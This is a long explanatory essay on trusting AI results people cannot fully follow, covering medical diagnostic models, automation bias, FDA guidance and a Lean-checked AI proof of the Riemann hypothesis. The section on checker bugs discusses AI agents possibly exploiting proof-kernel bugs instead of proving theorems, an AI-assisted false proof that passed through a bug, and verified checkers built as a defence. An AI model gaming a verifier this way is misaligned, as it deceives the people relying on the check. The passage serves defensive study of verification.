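RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, had a success rate of 19% in its original paper, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026). The comparison with the models' laboratory results is rough because the experiments were separate. GPT-6.2 had much more success with an easier task, redesigning the binding loops of six small antibodies that already worked. Of the 182 new versions, 128 bound.

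Binding is also only an early step towards a drug. OpenAI itself lists tests still to be done, including whether a design binds only to its target, stays stable, has the intended biological effect and is safe. Each needs its own experiment, and a design that passes one may fail another.

Competitions are starting to judge designs in the laboratory too. A contest launched in China in September 2026 will make and test at least 5,000 candidates free of charge and choose its winners largely on the results, according to ScienceNet's *“长江杯”全球AI蛋白质设计挑战赛启动* (2026). As in OpenAI's experiment, the organisers will screen the entries first, so a good design that fails the screening will not be tested. Testing a random sample of the rejected designs would show how often the screening excludes good ones.

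## Clinicians who use diagnostic models nobody can explain

A doctor who receives a diagnosis from a computer model usually has to act before anyone knows whether it was right, whereas a company can make a designed protein and learn within weeks whether it binds. Many people conclude that the doctor should see the model's reasons before acting. Others reply that doctors have never had such reasons for much of what they prescribe.

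### The argument from aspirin

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the best-known version of that reply in 2019. His first premise is that doctors already rely on treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century and still aren't sure why it helps. If good results can justify using a drug whose mechanism is unknown, then not knowing how a model works isn't enough reason to rule it out.

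His second premise is that medical explanations are often wrong. Doctors were misled by explanations they could follow in both breast cancer surgery and lung cancer prevention. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, but trials eventually showed that this was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. The researchers stopped the trial early because more of these people developed lung cancer and more of them died than in the comparison group.

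London's third premise is that a controlled trial can show that something works without showing why. He concludes that where causal knowledge is incomplete, tested accuracy is a better reason to trust a model than an explanation is. He contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where the theory is complete enough for an expert's explanation to count as good evidence. An engineer who can explain why a kitchen wall is safe to remove has better grounds for confidence than a doctor who can explain why a drug ought to work.

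London attaches conditions to this conclusion. He wants hospitals to use each model only for the task it was tested on, and wants the tests to cover patients from several places. He also asks for trials that compare the model with normal care and measure results that matter to patients, followed by regular audits.

These conditions matter because models differ from drugs. Every aspirin tablet contains the same molecule, but a model's accuracy can change when a hospital buys a new scanner or treats a different population. Trials of painkillers also measure pain, whereas many studies of diagnostic models measure only agreement with labels on old images. Few studies seem to follow a model in actual use, according to a review of the field, *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026). London's argument therefore supports the few opaque models that have passed such tests.

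### What a readable model might add

A model is *interpretable* if a person can follow how it reaches its output, as they can with a short list of rules or a points score. London wrote that a blanket preference for simpler models over more accurate ones is "simply a lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) reply in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* that a blanket preference for accuracy may also be a lethal prejudice.

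Hatherley and colleagues mainly argue that a diagnostic model helps patients only through what doctors do with it. People often stop using an algorithm after they see it make even a minor mistake. The paper cites research finding that this is most common among specialists and when users think the system is opaque. Suppose doctors are right 80% of the time on their own. If they followed an opaque model with 95% accuracy in a random half of their cases, they would be right 87.5% of the time. If they followed an interpretable model with 90% accuracy in a random nine-tenths of their cases, they would be right 89% of the time.

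Slightly different figures would favor the opaque model, so the argument depends on how doctors behave in practice. London's conditions already account for this, because a trial that measures patients' health would reflect the effects of any reluctance to use the model. The two sides disagree mostly about what to do before such a trial has been done.

Hatherley and colleagues also question whether hospitals have to choose between accuracy and interpretability. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that interpretable models are often as accurate as neural networks, especially on data such as tables of test results. If she is right, a hospital should ask for evidence that no interpretable model is as accurate before it buys an opaque one. London could agree, since he objects only to giving up accuracy.

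Both camps discuss a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated people with asthma as less likely to die than others because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. The researchers decided to use a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replies that the original model correctly predicted the risk of death under normal care, which is what its data recorded, and that the error would have been to use it to decide who needs that care. This diagnosis is fair, but the researchers discovered the pattern by reading the rules that a simpler model had learned from the same data. A hospital with only the opaque model might not have discovered it until patients were harmed.

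### Explanations produced after the fact

Developers often keep the opaque model and add a second program that estimates what influenced each output. This estimate is called a *post-hoc explanation*. For an X-ray, it is usually a heat map that colours the parts of the image that most affected the output.

Boris Babic and colleagues, in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), called such explanations "fool's gold". They argued that the second program only rationalises what the first one did, so doctors feel that they understand it when they don't. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched the model exactly would make the model unnecessary, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the model's output, but not how they influenced it. A bright patch over a lump in the lung could appear whether the model classified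 the lump as harmless or as cancer. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that some methods produced reassuring pictures even for untrained neural networks.

Hatherley has since defended these explanations with two other philosophers, Munch and Bjerring, in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025). They point out that people rely on human experts' accounts of their own judgments, even though those accounts often don't match how the experts reached them. An approximate explanation can still teach a doctor how the model's output would change if a patient's results were different. They cite a study by Julian Senoner and colleagues (2024), in which heat maps made radiologists 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions. With the maps, the radiologists were more likely to follow the model when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

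An explanation can help a doctor catch a model's mistake only if it looks different when the model is wrong. Adebayo's experiments with untrained networks show that some explanations don't, while the ones given to Senoner's radiologists seem to have done so. Babic's case against post-hoc explanations is therefore too sweeping, but the comparison with human experts doesn't justify such explanations in general. Each kind needs its own trial with the doctors who will use it, so the hospital still ends up relying on tested performance.

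### Patterns specialists cannot see

In the pneumonia case, doctors understood the pattern as soon as someone showed it to them, but other models use patterns that no specialist has been able to name. Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google, in *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning* (2018), trained a neural network on photographs of the back of the eye. Eye doctors can't tell a man's retina from a woman's by sight. Given one photograph of each, the network identified which was which 97% of the time. Predicting sex this way has little clinical use, but the finding was easy to check against medical records, and it showed that the photographs held information specialists had never noticed.

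A similar discovery with the ECG has a clinical use. In 2019 Zachi Attia and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic trained a network to recognise a weak heart, one that pumps out too little of its blood with each beat. Doctors normally diagnose this with an ultrasound scan, because the ECG may look normal. They trained the network on ECGs from nearly 45,000 patients who had also had the scan, then tested it on almost 53,000 others. It identified about 86% of the weak hearts and correctly cleared about 86% of the rest. Another of the group's networks could often identify patients who had episodes of irregular rhythm from an ECG recorded while the rhythm was normal.

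Some of the first network's false alarms may have been early warnings. Patients it flagged despite a normal ultrasound were about four times as likely to develop a weak heart later as those it cleared. A cardiologist checking its results at the time would have counted these flags as errors.

A cardiologist can't check such a model by studying the ECG harder, but she can order an ultrasound. Xiaoxi Yao and colleagues used this check in a randomised trial published in 2021. They divided 120 primary care teams, with 22,641 patients, into two groups and gave one group the network's results. Within 90 days, doctors had newly diagnosed a weak heart in 2.1% of patients in that group and 1.6% in the other. The ultrasound didn't depend on the network's reasoning, so doctors could use the network's result as a reason to order a scan and base the diagnosis on the scan. The trial didn't establish whether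 the patients lived longer.

### The MASAI mammography trial

Researchers have tested AI most thoroughly in breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. From April 2021 to December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, commercial software scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

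The final results appeared in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026). The table combines them with the detection rates the researchers had published earlier.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
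| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists also had 44% less reading to do.

*Interval cancers* are those diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They were the trial's main measure and a good independent check, because a tumour that screening missed can cause symptoms that lead to a diagnosis, whatever the software and the radiologists concluded.

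The trial aimed to show that AI support was not meaningfully worse, which the researchers defined in advance as a rate of interval cancers no more than 20% higher. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers could therefore rule out a 20% increase, but the results are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. AusDoc's headline, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, wrongly presents the fall as established. The evidence for an increase in cancers found at screening is much stronger.

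Screening with AI found roughly 75 more cancers than standard screening. Yet there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, 82 compared with 93, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have become apparent within two years. Some would have grown until the next screening round found them, and finding these early may save lives. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need. MASAI can't separate the two groups, and as Sánchez notes, it didn't measure deaths from breast cancer.

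Even so, this is close to the kind of evidence London asked for. The researchers compared the whole arrangement of software and radiologists with normal care, and they waited for the women's later diagnoses. A health service can reasonably adopt the system on these results, although they come from one product in one country. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says many Swedish regions have already started using it.

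### When the advice is wrong

MASAI showed that radiologists with the software did at least as well overall as radiologists without it. It wasn't designed to show whether radiologists using the software notice when it is wrong about a particular woman. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by asking 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the results.

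| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right. Breast radiologists have all the concepts they need to rate a mammogram, so a conceptual gap can't explain these errors. The danger is probably smaller in practice than in the study, because real systems make far fewer mistakes than 12 in 40 and the radiologists knew that no patient's treatment depended on their answers.

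Software can also mislead clinicians when it fails to flag an abnormality. In a small eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten British screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports a larger experiment in which radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. With AI support, they missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed without it. They also raised 53 false alarms, down from 124. The support made them less willing to call an image suspicious, and whether that is an improvement depends on how common cancer is among the women they screen.

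In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help doctors catch mistakes. They gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases of patients with sudden breathing failure and asked whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. Predictions from deliberately biased models, one of which diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points.

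Some of the clinicians also saw heat maps. When a model was biased, its map highlighted parts of the X-ray irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have warned them. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, compared with 11.3 for clinicians who saw no heat maps, and that difference could be due to chance. Without heat maps, using the models would lower a hospital's overall diagnostic accuracy if about one prediction in five came from a biased model.

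Language models give their reasons in fluent prose, which doctors might find easier to question than a heat map. In a trial that Ihsan Qazi and colleagues reported in 2025, 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's advice. The researchers put serious errors into the advice on three cases for half of the physicians, who scored 14 percentage points lower on average than the others. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which didn't prevent the harm. The course may have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison.

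Doctors also make the opposite mistake of ignoring good advice. Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 25 of 50 physicians access to GPT-4, a language model from 2023, while they worked on difficult cases. Those with access had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%. GPT-4 scored 92% by itself. The physicians would have done much better by copying its answers, and stronger systems such as MAI-DxO have probably widened this gap.

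Sánchez suggests an explanation that fits most of these results, though nobody has tested it directly. A radiologist can check a spot that software marks on a mammogram by looking at it, but checking a complete diagnosis takes nearly as much knowledge and effort as making one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another review, cites research in which people deferred more as outputs became harder to verify. If that holds generally, doctors will be least critical of the models whose reasoning they understand least.

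Some evidence suggests that doctors behave better on real wards than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a 2026 trial with real patients. A statistical classifier did little better than chance at identifying from physicians' notes which physicians had received a chatbot's assessment, so they weren't copying the chatbot wholesale. The comparison can't show what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

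Hospitals can also change when a doctor sees the model's advice. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring mention software that makes doctors record their own judgment first. For a mammogram, this would give the hospital two separate opinions to compare. It wouldn't help with the ECG network, because a cardiologist who can't see the pattern has no opinion about it to record.

### Whether doctors lose the skill to check

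Doctors who work with AI every day may also get worse at working without it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen as she works. In one randomised trial, it raised the share of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark possible adenomas during colonoscopies. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The doctors may have come to rely on the software's markers. But this was not a randomised trial, and the patients examined without the software in the later period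 may have differed from the earlier ones.

A Norwegian study published in June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues), found no such loss. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, before the doctors had the software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

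| | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors were no better or worse at finding growths after the software was introduced than before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth afterwards were 0.93 times what they had been (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish researchers' adjusted estimate of 0.69 lies outside that range.

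The Norwegian study is better designed than the Polish one, because Pedersen and colleagues planned it in advance and followed the same doctors throughout. But the two may not conflict. The software didn't improve the experienced Norwegian doctors' results while they had it, so perhaps they paid it little attention and never came to depend on it. The studies don't settle whether doctors lose skill when they rely on such a system.

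If they do, hospitals will find it harder to oversee the software, as Lange warned. *The oversight paradox*, a July 2026 opinion article from the World Economic Forum, recommends regular practice without AI, as pilots practise without the autopilot. This would suit colonoscopy, where doctors can find growths unaided, but it would help little where a model detects a pattern that no doctor could see.

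### The US test of independent review

Under American law, the regulation of some medical software depends on whether a clinician can check it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software, but in 2016 Congress exempted software that gives recommendations to health professionals and meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency currently interprets these criteria. The guidance isn't binding, but companies use it to predict what the FDA will do.

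The fourth criterion is that the software must be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them. The FDA recommends that the maker state in plain language:

- what the software is for, and for which patients
- what information it uses
- how the maker developed it and on what data
- how it performed in clinical studies
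- what is missing or unusual in the current patient's record

One program in the FDA's examples passes because it lists treatments for kidney failure and shows how the patient's details match the criteria in published guidelines. A kidney specialist can read the guidelines and disagree. Another program, trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites, uses the radiologist's report and the patient's record to suggest what to do after a mammogram. It fails because its maker reveals too little about the inputs and the data, and doesn't say which variables influenced the recommendation.

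Two items on the FDA's list, the data and the clinical studies, concern the software's track record rather than its reasoning. The developer of an opaque model could supply both. The model would probably still fail, because the FDA also says that recommendations should rest on information whose meaning the user can be expected to understand, which rules out a pattern that no specialist recognises.

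Most of the models in this debate count as devices whether or not a doctor can follow them. Software that analyses a medical image or an ECG is always a device under the first criterion. Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review it. The FDA has not said exactly which decisions count as urgent, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). In the agency's examples, a program that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble may be exempt, while one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours is a device.

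The 2026 guidance relaxes one requirement for exempt software. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, such software previously had to offer a list of options. The FDA will now tolerate a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A doctor who sees only one option has less reason to think of alternatives, so this change makes her own review more important.

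When software fails any criterion, it counts as a device, and its maker usually needs the FDA's permission to sell it. Many makers only have to show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which may not require a new trial. The FDA demanded more of a program that detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist checking its results. In a trial of 900 people with diabetes, the program identified 87.2% of those with the eye disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others, which met targets set in advance. Because no clinician would review the program's reasoning, the FDA had to rely on its measured accuracy when authorising it in 2018.

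The law thus lets a clinician's review replace the regulator's. This is sensible if clinicians who can review a recommendation do so and catch its errors. Dratsch's radiologists could have judged every mammogram for themselves, yet most of them missed most of the planted errors. The FDA discusses this tendency in the guidance, but mainly as a reason to treat urgent decisions differently. It says makers may "in some cases" need to test whether users can review the software properly. A stronger test would give intended users some wrong recommendations and count how many they reject.

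Even careful users can't detect some failures. Hundreds of US hospitals used a model that warned staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers did so, using the records of 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Nurses and doctors could see that many alerts were false, but they couldn't count the missed cases because the model had issued no alerts for those patients. The FDA's guidance now lists software that raises an alarm for sepsis as a medical device.

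## Machine-checked proofs that no mathematician has read

A diagnostic model with a good record can still be wrong about the next patient. Mathematicians have a stronger test, because a program can check every step of a proof written in Lean. In November 2026, this check let mathematicians accept a proof of the most famous open problem in their field within a day, although nobody had read it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

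Prime numbers get rarer as numbers get larger, and a standard formula estimates how many there are up to any given number. Up to one million, it gives about 78,628, and the true count is 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, implies that the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of the given number. In *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, Maier (2026) describes this bound as the best possible control over the count of primes.

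Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the *zeta function*. For numbers *s* greater than 1, this is the sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + …, and Riemann extended it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. According to the hypothesis, all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2, so they lie on a single line.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He published no paper, only 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines of Lean. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof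 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the length of a version in ordinary prose as 60,000 pages. Alpöge had first said it was more than 250,000, but later admitted that this was a joke.

The people who maintain Lean and its main library certified the proof the next day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, expresses "full confidence" in it.

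### What a proof checker does

Suppose someone wants to prove that two even numbers always add up to an even number. An even number is twice some whole number, so she calls the two numbers 2*m* and 2*n*. Their sum, 2*m* + 2*n*, equals 2(*m* + *n*) by the distributive law, so it is also twice a whole number. In Lean, she writes each step in a fixed notation. The *kernel*, a small program at the centre of Lean, then confirms that every step follows from a definition, a rule of logic or a theorem it has already accepted.

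The kernel can check these steps without an explanation of why anyone would take them. An idea new to every mathematician is no harder for it to check than the distributive law, even if a human referee would not understand the idea well enough to judge it.

Few people write every part of a formal proof from scratch. Mathlib, Lean's main library, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Anyone can use these in a new proof without proving the theorems again.

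### The four questions

Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explained what to ask before believing that a theorem is true because someone checked it in Lean. His post, the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), has four questions:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
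4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

A *formal statement* is a theorem written in a computer language, without its proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, the statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. In words, the statement is that for every complex number *s*, if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The condition excluding 1 is harmless. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it a value there.

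Code compiles when Lean can process every file without an error. Andrew Sutherland of MIT had compiled all 175,187 files by the afternoon of the release, as he records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people reported the same result within a day. Not everyone can always run this check. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem earlier in 2026, his own machine ran out of memory. He told the company he could say nothing until he had seen the code compile, and it lent him a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A check is less independent when it can run only on the developer's hardware.

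Code can compile and still fail to prove what it appears to prove. Its author could redefine the zeta function somewhere in the 17 million lines, or add the hypothesis as an axiom and "prove" it in one line. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Sutherland also listed the axioms the theorem depends on and found only Lean's three standard ones.

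To answer the fourth question, people ran the proof through several checkers written by different programmers in different languages. Nanoda took 28 minutes, and con-leche took just over three. Older versions of con-leche and a related checker returned no result because they could not handle one kind of definition in the proof. All these programs read an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere with them.

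Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines. An ordinary machine with 12 cores and 24 gigabytes of memory can build this version in an hour or two, according to Jay's *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (2026). Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all six checkers he ran accepted it.

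Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Anthropic's Claude Code to check the original proof, so AI from the same company helped to write the proof and to test it. They published their logs or scripts, and other people obtained the same results. The overlap would be worrying if their word were the only evidence.

### A version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false

Programs can answer the second, third and fourth questions. The first needs a person who knows both the mathematics and Lean, and Buzzard shows how easily it can go wrong.

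By Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is 3 or more. Buzzard writes a two-line formal version that covers all natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c*. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false. Lean still compiles it because it is well formed.

Anyone who looked for a proof would soon discover this particular mistake, because no proof exists. An AI system told to prove or disprove the statement could return a valid one-line disproof of "Fermat's Last Theorem".

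A mistake that makes the theorem too easy is more dangerous. Suppose someone formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem had restricted it to odd values of *a*, *b* and *c*. Powers of odd numbers are odd, and the sum of two odd numbers is even, so *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* could never equal *cⁿ*. A proof would take a few lines, and it would compile and prove the theorem as stated without exploiting a bug. But it wouldn't solve the problem that took mathematicians more than 350 years, and only someone who read the statement would notice.

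### Statements that run to thousands of lines

The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case, because its formal statement is short and Mathlib already had the definitions. Other theorems require far more reading. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is roughly a complete set of symmetries, and all finite groups are built from simple ones. The classification lists every finite simple group, including 26 exceptional ones, the *sporadic groups*.

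According to the Xena Project post, the file with Axiom's formal statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of an AI-written library, and about 5,600 of those lines contain definitions that affect what the statement means. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. He says Axiom's proof of the statement is by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

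That evidence helps detect only some errors. Suppose the theorem is only that every finite simple group appears on the list. If a faulty definition had left a real simple group off the list, the theorem would be false and nobody could have proved it. But if the list included an entry that does not belong there, the theorem would be only slightly weaker, and the proof would still go through.

Experts can test a definition without knowing or relying on the proof, by using the definition to derive facts they already know. Mathlib contains a proof that its zeta function equals π²/6 at 2, as Euler found, and a badly wrong definition would probably not give that value. Similarly, someone could prove that Axiom's version of the smallest sporadic group has 7,920 elements, which is the correct number.

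The amount of reading will probably increase as AI systems take on more advanced problems. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, not counting any proof.

The Lean code released with a paper does not always cover the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Buzzard counts 290 that came with Lean code. In about 38 of those, the code neither states nor proves the main result. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main theorem in these papers, but a reader who saw Lean code next to a paper might easily assume that it did.

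The code can also prove the right theorem by a different argument from the written one. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows this for OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids, can break down in finite time. A valid check therefore establishes the theorem, but the written argument could still contain mistakes.

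Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve, so no program can translate every text faithfully. An expert may still be able to confirm that one short statement has been translated faithfully, just as programmers can show that a particular program will finish even though no method works for all programs.

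### Bugs in the checker

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with the help of AI. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. Kumar's code passed Lean's kernel, but only because the kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions. Another user reduced the code to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the developers posted a fix within an hour of hearing about the bug.

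The usual protection against such bugs is to check the proof with a second program, but here that failed too. The false proof also passed a week-old copy of nanoda, which had a different bug that its developers had since fixed. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its author had copied that part of the kernel's design, so passing that check would not have been further evidence that the proof was valid.

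Some people feared that an AI agent would look for a bug instead of a proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has not seen an agent try this unless told to, but that AI models have become very good at finding such bugs. An OpenAI researcher used a model to find several more in the kernel, and nanoda caught all of them.

Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, concluded that the real remedy was a checker that comes with a proof of its own reliability. Under his supervision, Claude wrote con-leche and proved that it never accepts a proof of a false statement, provided that standard set theory contains no contradiction. Mathematicians can't avoid this kind of assumption, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the software that turns con-leche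 into a running program could still have a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, and then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same procedure.

The official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, which looks circular, and a bug in the kernel might have let a faulty proof through. A false theorem would be accepted by every checker only if it got past the kernel, exploited a real flaw in con-leche that the faulty proof had concealed, and also got past nanoda and the others. People must still read the theorem about con-leche to make sure that it guarantees what they think it does, so Buzzard's first question applies to the checker as well.

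The size of proofs is a growing problem. One collection of Lean proofs exceeds 50 million lines, and de Moura says the current way of running external checkers doesn't work at that scale.

### Twelve referees and the Kepler conjecture

Mathematicians accepted proofs they could not fully check long before 2026. In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than a grocer's stack of oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that split the problem into many cases and used a computer to handle them. According to Riehl's *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?*, a panel of 12 referees reported after four years that they were 99% certain the proof was correct, but could not check all the computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* published the proof in 2005.

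The referees said how sure they were and what they had not checked, which is more than most experts do. But their 99% was a subjective estimate. They had no record of how often proofs that seemed equally certain had turned out to be wrong, so nobody could say whether the error rate was one in a hundred or one in ten.

Hales and his collaborators later removed the doubt by writing the whole argument in a formal language, which Hales estimates took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. They already knew why the proof worked and wanted to be certain that it did. With the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians are certain that it is true but are still trying to understand why.

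Proofs written in ordinary prose can also take a long time to check. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

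### Why the theorem is true

McBurnett reports that Buzzard told *The Register*, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Length is no longer the main obstacle, since Sernau's compact version is less than a sixth as long as the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. His team also released an annotated edition of about 300,000 lines for human readers.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components and shows where the difficulty lies. The proof first establishes an upper bound on a certain sum over the primes. A zero of the zeta function to the right of the critical line would contradict this bound. Zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs, so there are none to the left either. The steps after the bound are well understood. The hard part is proving the bound, which needs very long chains of constructions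 from a distant part of number theory. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. In its current draft, the bound depends on 13 hypotheses, none of which the guide proves outright.

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede think something essential is missing from such a proof. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that proofs have a special standing because they give people reasons that don't depend on anyone's word. Mathematicians often trust one another in practice, but in principle any of them can check a proof alone. This requires a proof to be *intelligible*, meaning that people can grasp its ideas, and *shareable*, meaning that they can pass those ideas on. De Toffoli and Duede admit that ordinary proofs are full of gaps and small mistakes, and that many people regard formal proofs as the ideal. They suggest mathematicians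 may now need a different ideal.

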